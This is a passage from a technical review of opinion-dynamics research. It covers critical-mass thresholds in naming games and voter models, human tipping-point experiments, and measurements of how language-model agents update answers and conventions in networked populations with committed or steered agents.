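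A simpler version, in which only the listener updates, has a lower threshold of 7.2%. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives this threshold from equations for the share of agents in each state.

Let u be the chance that a listener hears "yes". Each "yes" moves a movable agent one step toward "yes", and each "no" moves it one step back. If u stayed constant, the shares of movable agents on "no", undecided and on "yes" would settle in the proportions (1−u)² : u(1−u) : u². Undecided agents say "yes" half the time. The chance that a movable agent says "yes" when it speaks is therefore

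g(u) = u(1+u) / [2(1−u+u²)].

If movable agents hear "yes" 10% of the time, they say it only 6% of the time. Whenever u is below one half, they pass on "yes" less often than they hear it, and the committed agents have to make up the shortfall. With a committed share p, the population is in balance when u = p + (1−p)g(u), or

p = u(1−2u)/(2−u).

The right-hand side is zero at u = 0, rises to a maximum of 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072, near u = 0.27, and returns to zero at u = 1/2. If p is above 0.072, the committed agents more than make up the shortfall at every level of u, and "yes" grows until everyone has adopted it. If p is 0.05, there are two balance points, at u = 12.5% and u = 40%. "Yes" grows to 12.5% of what agents hear and stops there, unless random variation pushes it above 40%, in which case it spreads further.

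In the voter model, an agent that hears "yes" with probability u also says it with probability u, so there is no shortfall. The balance condition becomes u = p + (1−p)u, whose only solution is u = 1 when p is above zero. Even a single zealot pushes the population toward "yes" from any starting point, so there is no threshold.

Below the naming game's threshold, "yes" still wins eventually in a finite population, since consensus on "no" is impossible. But Zhang and colleagues report that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, whereas above the threshold it grows logarithmically. In a large population, "yes" therefore wins quickly above the critical mass but would take longer than a human lifetime below it.

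The result doesn't depend on one exact rule. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, varied how often undecided speakers say "yes" and how often undecided listeners stay undecided, and still found a critical mass.

### How the network moves the threshold

Sparse links lower the critical mass. On random networks, Zhang and colleagues find that it falls to about 8.2% when agents average ten links and about 5% when they average four. One likely reason is that sparse links spread the committed agents' influence unevenly. If 5% of agents are committed, everyone on a complete network hears them about 5% of the time. If each agent has only four neighbours, roughly 81% of agents have no committed neighbour, and the other 19% hear one about a quarter of the time or more. Converting an agent takes repeated exposure, so committed agents can achieve more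 by influencing a few agents strongly than by influencing everyone weakly. The converts can then help persuade their own neighbours.

Communities have the opposite effect. Mistry and colleagues ran the listener-only game on a network of 1,222 American political blogs, which splits into a liberal and a conservative community of similar size. They chose committed agents at random from one community and started everyone else on the old answer. The committed agents had to make up about 15% of all blogs, or about 30% of their community, to bring 95% of the network over to their answer. When the researchers reshuffled the links to remove the communities, while keeping each blog's number of links the same, the threshold fell to 8.8% of all blogs.

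The reshuffling preserved degree, so degree can't explain that difference. A close-knit community protected the blogs on the other side, which mostly heard one another. The committed agents needed no such protection, so being in one didn't help them. When Mistry and colleagues instead committed the most active blogs, which also had the most links, the thresholds dropped to 5% with communities and 0.9% without them.

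Other changes to the model can reduce the critical mass to almost nothing. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) has agents talk in groups instead of pairs. In one simulation, on a real social network of 327 people, a single committed agent overturned the convention when agents often failed to settle on an answer even though their group could have agreed.

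*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) uses a majority rule in which agents also count what they saw in earlier rounds. Committed agents can swap places with neighbours. In many configurations the whole population eventually adopted the new answer, so the paper turns to how long this took. Movement sped up adoption the most. A committed agent that moves can join others in outvoting one neighbourhood and then go on to the next, which fixed internal links don't allow.

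Internal links could still help committed agents whose commitment isn't permanent. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes naming games in which commitment varies in strength and can grow through contact with agents of the same opinion. Stronger commitment lowers the critical mass, so in these games conversations between committed agents can help their answer spread.

### Experiments with people

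The best-known human test is reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Online groups first settled on a shared name for an image. Confederates of the researchers then pushed a different name and never gave it up. The experiment had 194 participants in ten groups, and confederates made up between 15% and 35% of each group, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024). Groups switched to the new name once confederates made up about 25% of their members.

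That is well above the naming game's 10%. People probably weigh more than their last conversation or two, and in the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their results, the threshold depends on how many past interactions people remember. Ten groups are also too few to locate a threshold very precisely. The experiment didn't test the effect of internal links, because participants and confederates were in a complete network and only the number of confederates varied. The confederates would have ignored one another's answers anyway.

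Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) varied the network in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, keeping about 101 links in each version. In 81 sessions of up to a minute, the same 36 students each controlled one position and chose red or blue, seeing only their neighbours' current choices. They earned money only if all 36 agreed. Some would earn more if the group agreed on red and others if it agreed on blue, for instance $1.25 against $0.75.

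In 27 of these sessions, the researchers gave the 6, 9 or 14 positions with the most links a preference for one colour and the rest a preference for the other. The students reached agreement in 24 of them, every time on the minority's colour. Typically the majority's colour took the lead early and then lost it rapidly. The students were closer to biased agents than to zealots, since even the highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 sessions that ended in agreement.

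These minorities may have won because they had more internal links or simply because they had more links, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Kearns and colleagues selected the minorities by total links. Well-linked positions in such networks are often linked to one another, so the minorities probably had extra internal links as well. But a member of a minority of six can have at most five internal links, and any further links had to reach outsiders. No session kept the members' total links fixed while changing how many were internal.

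Total links would be enough to explain the result. Players could see how many other neighbours each of their neighbours had, and 27 players reported following well-linked neighbours or being more stubborn when they had many links themselves. The results can also be explained without a threshold. Kearns and colleagues simulated players who chose a colour with probability proportional to its payoff times the share of neighbours showing it, and the simulated times to agreement correlated at 0.60 with the real ones. Their simulated rule is essentially the copying rule of Petsinis and colleagues, with each neighbour on the preferred colour counting as 1.67 neighbours when the payoffs are $1.25 and $0.75.

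The other 54 sessions come closer to isolating the effect of internal links. Each had two groups of 18 students with opposite preferences, and the ratio of cross links to internal links ranged from 1:2 to 2:1. The students agreed within the minute in 14 of the 18 sessions with the most cross links, but in only 17 of the 36 with fewer, so a higher share of internal links made agreement less likely. Since the groups were the same size, we can't tell from these sessions whether internal links help a minority win.

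Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*. They put 456 students in 16 groups of about 28 and had them answer questions about current affairs on a scale from 1 to 99. Three times per question, each student saw the opinions of five others and could revise their own answer. In each group, the researchers identified a minority of seven students with similar opinions far from the mainstream. In half of the groups, they arranged for each minority member to start out seeing three other minority members among the five, compared with about one under random assignment.

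The clustered minorities moved toward the majority more slowly, and the majority moved somewhat toward them. Both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.008 and p = 0.041) but modest, and clustering never reversed a group's overall opinion. Each participant always saw five people, so hearing from more people doesn't explain either effect.

The design favoured the minority more than Model I did, though. Wu and colleagues changed whom minority members saw, while majority members still saw a random selection of the group. This protected the minority from the majority's influence while keeping its opinions visible to the majority, which is impossible when every link works in both directions. In other groups, they showed all participants mostly opinions close to their own, which helped the minority hold its position in later rounds but weakened its influence on the majority over time.

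The result also doesn't prove that people follow a threshold rule, because someone who moves toward the average of the five opinions on the screen would also drift less when three come from allies. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to add allies one at a time, as in the six-neighbour example, and check whether drift changes suddenly.

People who can choose their own links may not form such clusters. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* describes a colour game in which each player could earn a bonus if the whole network converged on their preferred colour. When players could choose their links, they tended to avoid those who already agreed with them.

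## How a language-model agent changes its answer after hearing others

The network results have to assume how a single agent responds to others. Researchers can measure that response directly in a language model by putting it in the same situation thousands of times and recording what it does each time, which they can't do with a person.

The voter model assumes that an agent changes its answer only by adopting one it has just heard, so two agents that agree don't change each other's answers. It also assumes that an agent without a bias has no tendency of its own toward either answer, and that only the answer itself affects the agent that hears it, not how the other agent words it. Majority and threshold rules without noise make the same assumptions.

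*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tests a version of each assumption in eight language models from four families. The models have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

### Reading an agent's confidence

Dhayalkar measures credence, the probability an agent gives to a claim being true, rather than a yes/no answer. The 45 claims consist of 15 true ones (e.g. octopuses have three hearts), 15 popular myths (e.g. goldfish remember things for three seconds), and 15 that nobody has settled.

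Each measurement is a short chat. Dhayalkar asks the agent for its confidence as a two-digit percentage, then writes a reply on its behalf, say 20, so that the figure looks like the agent's own earlier opinion. The next message reports another participant's estimate, say 80%, and asks for an updated figure. The agent's earlier figure and the peer's each take seven values from 5% to 95%, and the peer's message comes in four wordings. Including a control condition with no peer message, there are 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in all.

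The model never has to write its updated figure. Before producing any piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and Dhayalkar reads these probabilities for the digits. If p(k) is the probability that the model would write the number k, then

credence = (1/99) · Σ k · p(k), summed over k from 0 to 99.

A model that would write 60 with probability 0.7 and 80 with probability 0.3 has a mean answer of 66, which gives a credence of 66/99, or 0.67. Reading the same chat again gives the same value to within 0.005, so random sampling adds no meaningful noise to the results.

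The peer's effect is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes:

weight = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence).

An agent that starts at 0.20, hears 0.80 and moves to 0.50 has a weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.95 instead, its weight is 1.25, and if it drops to 0.05, its weight is −0.25. Models in which agents average their opinions allow only weights from 0 to 1.

### Moves that averaging doesn't allow

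All eight models often broke this limit. In the table, "range" means the interval between the agent's old credence and the peer's, and "drift" means the average change in the mean credence of two agents after each has heard the other.

| Model | Moves outside the range | Of all moves, outside and against the model's own drift | Moves away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims |
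|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

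The first column overstates how strangely the models react to a peer. In one combination out of seven, the peer states the agent's own number, so any change falls outside the range. Models also change their number when a message only asks them to reconsider. The second column excludes changes in that same direction, and it is 13% or less for every model except the smallest.

The same caution applies to moves away from the peer, which Dhayalkar counts only where the two credences differ by at least 0.30. Gemma-2 9B made about 1,220 of these moves. Every one is also a move outside the range, and the model made only about 430 moves outside the range against its own drift. More than 60% of its apparent rejections of the peer therefore seem to be drift that would have happened anyway.

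Real rejections do occur, including in larger models. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters labeled texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. Each model then saw a dissenting peer's label and explanation and decided again. Peers usually had a strong effect, but in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the model favored its own label more strongly than before. Qwen 72B, one of the two largest models, reacted this way most strongly.

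In a yes/no vote, an agent that answers "yes", hears "no" and becomes surer of "yes" still answers "yes". The voter model can account for this with a lower copying probability. A switch after hearing an agent that agrees is a more serious problem, because the voter model doesn't allow it. If language-model agents do this, two agents that agree can still change each other's answers, so even a population in full agreement can start to change again.

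Laustsen and colleagues also support one assumption of the biased-voter model, that an agent's readiness to copy doesn't depend on who is speaking. Susceptibility varied about twice as much between listeners as persuasiveness did between speakers. A model's consistency didn't reliably predict its susceptibility. Gemma 27B gave about 98% of the texts in the sarcasm task the same label in all ten repetitions, yet it was the easiest model to persuade. An operator therefore can't assume that a steered agent will keep its answer after hearing others just because it always gives that answer when asked alone.

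### Agents that drift on their own

The second assumption fails more clearly. The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in true and false claims by about the same amount, so they were tending to assent rather than weighing evidence. Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 became more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones, as a well-informed agent would. But this is also a drift, and it pushes every agent in the population the same way.

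Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separate the other agent's influence from the model's own biases. They gave pairs of agents opposing or matching opinions on 12 topics, let them argue for five rounds, and fitted an equation to every change of opinion. The equation has one term for the other agent's opinion and one for each of three biases: a pull toward the model's default stance on the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull toward whatever the first speaker said. In most of the six models, the default stance was the strongest influence, ahead of the other agent's opinion. Opinions usually settled near the default within a round or two, even when the prompt had assigned a very different opinion.

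An opinion that an operator writes into a prompt may therefore fade within a few exchanges. Training can change the opinion an agent drifts toward. Brockers and colleagues trained copies of one model on Telegram messages about climate change, giving each copy messages with a different stance, and the opinion each copy drifted toward shifted accordingly. In voter-model terms, such an agent is closer to a biased agent than to a zealot, because others can still persuade it to change its answer, but it tends to return to it.

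The third assumption, that wording doesn't matter, also fails. Dhayalkar's four messages all contain the same number, but one is worded as certain, another as a guess, and a third is just long. In most models, the wording changed how much weight an agent gave to the peer, and length alone didn't explain the change. Small differences added up when Dhayalkar simulated whole populations. With everything else identical, Qwen2.5 3B agents ended at an average credence of 0.30 if their messages sounded certain and 0.61 if they hedged.

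### From one exchange to a population

To see what these responses do in a group, Dhayalkar placed 12 real agents on a complete, ring, star or small-world network. In each of eight rounds, every agent heard one neighbour's credence. Each model completed 80 runs on four claims (one true, two false and one unsettled).

The gap between the most and least confident agents widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, though it could never widen if agents simply averaged their credences. Changing the network changed the agents' final credence on the false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model changed it by up to 0.82. Gemma-3 4B agents finished with a credence of 0.79 on these claims, and Llama agents with 0.14.

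Running 10,000 real agents would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar simulated them. For each model, claim and wording, Dhayalkar measured an agent's new credence at 49 combinations of its old credence and a peer's credence. Filling in the values between these points gave a fitted rule, which replaced the model in the simulation. On the 12-agent runs, plain averaging's errors in predicting the next round were 1.3 to 4 times as large as the fitted rule's.

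Each model's rule was then simulated in 1,620 runs of 30 rounds on 27 random networks. Populations of four models, including Qwen2.5 7B, usually ended up believing the false claims. This happened in 83% of runs for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Gemma-3 4B, although both models slightly lower their credence in false claims on average. That average is evidently too crude to predict the outcome, because it covers 15 myths and all starting credences, while the runs used two myths and stayed mostly at particular credences.

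Dhayalkar measured the network's connectivity by its average degree and by its "algebraic connectivity", a number that is zero for a network in separate pieces and generally rises as the network becomes harder to split. Together, these measures explained practically none of the variation in the final average credence. Dhayalkar also tested stubborn agents that rated the claim at 0.95 whatever they heard. Raising their share from zero to 10% changed the final average by at most 0.15. The main effect was to prevent agreement, which Dhayalkar defines as a standard deviation below 0.12. The share of runs that reached agreement fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to zero for Llama.

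### How far the two findings reach

The finding about connectivity contradicts classical theory less than the paper's title suggests. In averaging models, algebraic connectivity determines how fast agents agree, not what they agree on. If the starting opinions are unrelated to the agents' positions, the expected final average equals the starting average on every connected network. The voter model gives a similar result, because the degree-weighted share that determines who wins doesn't depend on connectivity. However, the final average was often only weakly related to the starting one, which contradicts both models.

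These runs also don't test internal links, because Dhayalkar varied the number of stubborn agents but not how they were linked to one another, and the networks had no built-in communities. Each stubborn agent was simulated as a fixed number, whereas a real steered agent could give reasons or repeat itself to another agent that remembers earlier exchanges. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions that committed agents have overturned established conventions in naming games between language models.

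If the standard deviation covers all agents, the stubborn ones may account for part of the loss of agreement just by being counted. For example, if 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and the rest all agree on 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.195, which is too high for the run to count as agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's runs also stopped counting as agreement on the true claim, where its other agents end up fairly close to the stubborn ones.

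The limit of 30 rounds matters for small groups. In the voter model on a complete network, a population with 1% zealots would still have about three quarters of its holdouts unconverted after 30 sweeps, compared with about 5% if zealots made up 10%. If agents moved halfway toward each peer they heard, 10% stubborn agents would lift an average of 0.50 to about 0.85 in that time. Dhayalkar's stubborn agents had much less effect, so the time limit doesn't explain their failure at 10%. With some language models, the other agents were already close to 0.95, which left little to gain. With the rest, the other agents' drift opposed the stubborn agents' influence.

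Other experiments show that the network can matter a great deal when agents' links depend on their opinions. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. In one set-up, 10 agents strongly agreed that it remains the same ship and 90 strongly disagreed. With Llama 3.2 3B, most of the population came to agree when all links ran between the two camps, but the majority kept its opinion when all links ran within them. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions on any network until the researchers told them how their neighbours' opinions were distributed. After that, the minority grew substantially only when all links ran between the camps.

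Cross links therefore carried the minority's answer to the majority, while internal links kept it from spreading. But the links were probably not the only reason the minority succeeded under Llama, because Llama agents also drifted toward agreement when the camps were equally large. The links determined how far the population could drift.

The network also matters for predicting individual agents. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a rule to thousands of groups of 32 agents. An agent's chance of answering "yes" follows the same S-shaped curve as in the noisy majority rule, except that the agent's own leaning is added to the pressure from its neighbours. On questions not used to fit it, the rule predicted an agent's next answer with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A version that replaced the neighbours with the average of the whole group scored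 54% to 73%. Knowing who is linked to whom is more important in these networks because they included unfriendly ties. The rule worked about as well for a group of 64 in which half the agents ran on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4, so it isn't limited to small models.

A group's average is easier to predict than its individual members. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) reproduced the level of consensus in every scenario using only the overall mix of beliefs and each agent's tendency to keep its own belief. Network structure changed the size of the effects but not their direction.

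### The number of contacts changes the response

All the rules so far apply to every agent in the same way, however many neighbours it has. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether this holds for one 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The prompt shows the agent a political post, states that m of the k accounts it follows support the post, and asks whether to share it. They asked the question 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

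The language model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent in the voter model would respond the same way in both cases. With 20 contacts, the language-model agent was more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, while with 152 contacts about 10% was enough. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one contact out of three had shared, the agent shared a post about the right to own a gun 82% of the time, but none of the other three posts more than 23% of the time.

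Baumann and Starnini used the measured probabilities to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 real agents, including how many agents must share a post at the start for it to reach most of the network. The predictions were close, though two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The errors were large when the measurements were replaced with a single curve for all agents, based only on the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared the post. On networks with hubs, the reach predicted from this curve was off by an average of 17% to 38% of the population.

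Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the close fit is not very surprising. Their agents have no memory and see only the post and the two numbers, so a complete table of responses must describe their behavior. It is more informative that the prediction fails badly when the table leaves out the number of contacts.

In Model II, adding links within a steered subgroup changes who hears whom and also raises the members' degrees, so a smaller share of their contacts would be enough to convince agents like these. The experiment doesn't show whether internal links protect an answer, because an agent that has shared a post can't take it back.

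### Agents that repeat what they mostly hear

Minegishi and colleagues measured a response rule for agents that do have a memory and can change back. Their naming game uses meaningless five-letter labels, so no label is correct and training gives the agents no reason to prefer one. A speaker looks at the last 20 labels it has heard and says one, and a randomly chosen listener adds it to its own memory. Most runs used 24 agents from one model family, with eight each of a large, a medium and a small model. Each group of eight started with its memories filled with a different label.

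In all seven families, the population most often settled on the label of the strongest model. In a version with two labels, Claude Opus 5 won 39 of 48 runs against Claude Haiku 4.5. The fitted rule explains this by how strongly each model exaggerates the majority in its memory. With two labels, if a share m of the memory is "yes", the agent says "yes" with probability

m + w · m(1−m)(2m−1),

where w is what the paper calls assertion strength. At w = 0 the agent repeats a random entry from its memory, which is the voter model's rule applied to a memory. At w = 1 it behaves as if it drew three entries at random and said whichever label was in the majority. The largest Gemma 4 model has w = 3.44, so it says "yes" 77% of the time when its memory is 60% "yes". Around an even split, each additional "yes" it hears counts about 2.7 times as much as it would at w = 0. Messages from fellow members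 should therefore help such an agent keep its answer more than they would in the voter model.

The rule predicts the group's behavior only moderately well. The change it predicts in each round correlates with the actual change at 0.55 to 0.65 in the three families the researchers fitted it to. The order of assertion strengths matches the order of win rates in all nine comparisons within these families. However, Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same runs, and they call the agreement a consistency test rather than a prediction. The account also fits poorly in the 7% to 9% of runs that the smallest model won.

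Every agent in this game could hear all the others, so the strong models' advantage didn't come from how the agents were linked. Nor did it come from a preference for their own label. If the steered agents in an experiment run on a stronger model than the others, researchers could easily mistake this advantage for an effect of steering. The advantage may not extend to other tasks, though. When Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family, and the agents exchanged explanations as well as labels, the larger models weren't systematically more persuasive.

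### A drift that everyone shares

In the biased-voter formula of Czaplicka and colleagues, only the population's average bias matters on a complete network. A drift shared by all agents is a bias with γ = 1, so it counts in full, while the bias of a 10% subgroup counts for a tenth of its strength.

The running example shows how quickly this swamps the subgroup. Let every agent have a shared drift u, positive toward "yes" and negative toward "no", and let the 100 steered agents have an extra 0.01. The average bias is then u + 0.001. From an even start among 1,000 agents, "yes" wins with these probabilities:

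| Shared drift u | Nobody steered | 100 agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| −0.002 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| +0.002 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| +0.01 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

When the drift is as strong as the steering, neither the steered agents nor the links among them make a visible difference. In the estimates for the rewired networks, Model II raised the steered agents' share of all link ends from 10% to 17.2%, so the average bias, weighted by links, becomes u + 0.00172. With a drift of −0.0014, the larger share turns a slight disadvantage for "yes" into a slight advantage and raises its chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.56. With a drift of −0.01, "yes" almost never wins on either network.

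Zealots can hold out against a stronger drift, but they too can stall. Suppose a share s of a large, completely linked population always says "yes", and the rest copy "yes" with probability (1−u)/2 and "no" with probability (1+u)/2, so that u now measures a drift toward "no". Balancing the switches in the two directions gives the share of movable agents on "yes" at which the process comes to rest:

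s(1−u) / [2u(1−s)].

If this is one or more, the zealots convert everyone. With 10% zealots, the drift must be below about 0.053 for that to happen. At a drift of 0.1, they convert only half of the movable agents, and at 0.2 only 22%. This resembles Dhayalkar's finding that stubborn agents break up agreement but don't win. A modest drift in everyone else is enough to produce this result, without any unusual response to peers.

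Some of the drift in language models occurs without any disagreement, as the control condition showed, and it has a different effect from a bias in copying. If each of 1,000 agents falls back to "no" on its own in one turn out of 100, that has about the same effect as adding 10 zealots for "no". A hundred zealots for "yes" would then keep about 91% of the other agents at "yes" on average, and unanimity wouldn't last.

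### Estimating the bias strength of a steered agent

We can estimate the bias strength v from two switching rates. Let p₊ be how often the steered agent switches from "no" to "yes" after hearing a "yes", and p₋ how often it switches from "yes" to "no" after hearing a "no". In the biased-voter model, p₊ = (1+v)/2 and p₋ = (1−v)/2, so v = p₊ − p₋.

Measured rates needn't add up to one, as the model's rates do. An agent may switch readily in both directions, or rarely in either. Dividing by the sum corrects for this:

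v = (p₊ − p₋) / (p₊ + p₋).

The sum affects only how fast answers change, as long as the unsteered agents have about the same sum. If steering makes an agent slower to switch in both directions, that agent also influences the population less often, and the difference should be divided by the unsteered agents' sum rather than by its own.

The same test on an unsteered copy of the agent measures the shared drift. Suppose the unsteered agent switches to "yes" 80% of the time and to "no" 70% of the time, while the steered agent's rates are 85% and 65%. The shared drift is then 0.10/1.50, or 0.067, and the steered agent's bias is 0.20/1.50, or 0.133, so steering adds 0.067. If a tenth of the population is steered, steering contributes 0.0067 to an average bias of 0.073, and about nine tenths of the population's push toward "yes" would exist without it.

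Weak biases take many trials to detect. When both rates are near one half, a bias of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero after about 200 trials in each direction. A bias of 0.01, the value in the running example, takes about 20,000. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, as Dhayalkar does for digits, removes the sampling noise but works only for models that expose them.

The trials should use the same message format as the population, because wording changes the response. Half of them should use the negated statement, as Brockers and colleagues do, to separate a preference for the answer's content from a habit of saying "yes". A separate series with no message would measure how often the agent switches by itself. A few trials with several neighbours, some for and some against, would test whether the agent copies one neighbour at a time, as it must for a single v to describe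 it.

An agent that never gives up "yes" in these 200 trials has an estimated v of 1, as a zealot would, but the result is also compatible with a switching rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the agent could change its answer several times in a run of several hundred sweeps.

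## How large a committed group must be in populations of language models

Researchers have measured the critical mass in populations of language-model agents as well as in people. Unless noted, any agent in this section's experiments can meet any other, so the results depend on how many agents are committed and not on how they are linked.

### The naming game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game in populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each pick a name from a short list of letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

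An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five interactions, showing its own pick, its partner's pick and the points for each. The prompt doesn't mention a population, so it reads as if the agent were playing 100 rounds with a single partner. The researchers shuffled the list of names for every agent each time, so that no name could benefit from its position.

The prompt doesn't tell agents how to use their memory, but they behaved as if they followed a simple rule. In a test with two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with one interaction in memory repeated their previous name 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Populations of all four models tested settled on a single name, and those of three models did so within about 15 rounds.

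### A preference that single agents don't have

Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with a coin toss. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 populations, 36 of 40 Llama 2 populations, and 26 of 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so it is uncertain whether Claude populations favor M.

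For Llama 3.1, the preference appears once agents have a mixed history. Agents that picked M and then Q, and mismatched both times, returned to M 85% of the time, while agents that picked Q and then M, and also mismatched both times, returned to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the third pick was M 56% of the time. Agents therefore encounter M more often, and each match on M makes them more likely to repeat it.

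An operator who tests agents only with an empty memory would miss this preference, so trials that estimate an agent's bias need to include the kinds of history it would have in the population.

Critics have suggested that the models were reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point to the collective bias, which appeared even when individual agents had none. A memorised description of the game could explain why agents coordinate, but hardly why they prefer M to Q.

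### Why one direction takes more agents than the other

To measure the critical mass, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one name and then introduced committed agents that always picked the other. They counted the convention as overturned when agents again chose matching names in 95% of recent interactions. For three of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

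| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) | 10 |

The Llama 3 figures are the least certain, with only three runs per test, and the hardest to compare, because those agents had a shorter memory of three interactions. One agent is about 4% of a population of 24, so the other thresholds can't be more precise than that.

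M is the favoured name in all four models, and it was harder to overturn in every model except Claude, whose preference was weak. The way Llama 3.1 agents respond to conflicting evidence may explain why. After one match on Q followed by one mismatch, an agent gave up Q 94% of the time, compared with 84% for M when the names were reversed. Agents with conflicting evidence therefore lean toward M, which helps a committed group promoting M and hinders one promoting Q.

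The theory of the naming game gives an idea of how much this matters. In the listener-only version described earlier, undecided agents say "yes" half the time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a naming game in which such agents have a fixed bias instead. If they say "yes" with probability q, the earlier derivation gives a balance at

p = u(1 − q − u)/(1 − qu),

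where p is the committed share and u is how often agents hear "yes". The critical mass is the largest value that p takes as u varies. It is 7.2% at q = 0.5, but 2.5% at q = 0.7 and 13.7% at q = 0.3. The last two values are close to the 2% and 12.5% for Llama 3, although its agents don't follow exactly this rule.

But the formula can't account for Llama 3.1 or Llama 2. Even if undecided agents never say "yes", the critical mass it predicts rises only to 25%, well below 42% or 67%. Unlike agents in the theoretical game, Llama 3.1 agents can say a name they no longer remember. Populations that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. Such unprompted returns to M work against a group promoting Q much as agents committed to M would.

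Llama 2 agents were slow to abandon either name, so preference alone doesn't explain their high thresholds. The 30-round limit may also have excluded populations that would have switched later.

Thresholds measured in populations of 24 agents may not apply to larger ones. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the collective preference strengthens as a population grows, until every population that reaches consensus from the same starting conditions picks the same name. The population size at which this happens ranges from two agents to about 10,000 simulated agents, depending on the model and the names. A less favoured name that sometimes wins by chance in a small population may therefore never win in a large one without committed agents.

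### Thresholds in smaller models

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The naming game again had 24 agents with a memory of five interactions, but it used ten names. The committed share varied from 10% to 40%, and Bin Tareaf defined the critical mass as the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

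| Critical mass | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 14B |
| 30% | Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B |
| 40% | Qwen3 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3 mini |
| Not reached at 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

Two other models never formed a convention, and Bin Tareaf didn't run the test on the last one. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to tip. Within the Qwen3 family, the threshold was lowest for the largest model and highest for the second largest.

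Bin Tareaf compares these figures with a human critical mass of 21% to 25%, from the experiment by Centola and colleagues, and notes that no model falls inside that range. For the two models at 20%, the difference is too small to mean much, because a fifth of 24 agents is 4.8 and five agents would be 21%. The other models seem to need a larger committed group than people do, though the true threshold could be somewhat below the smallest tested share that worked.

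Each model has only one figure, not a separate one for each direction. That figure probably describes the harder direction, because the established name tends to be one the model already favours. In five models, agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, agreement took longer, but these models still settled on the same name.

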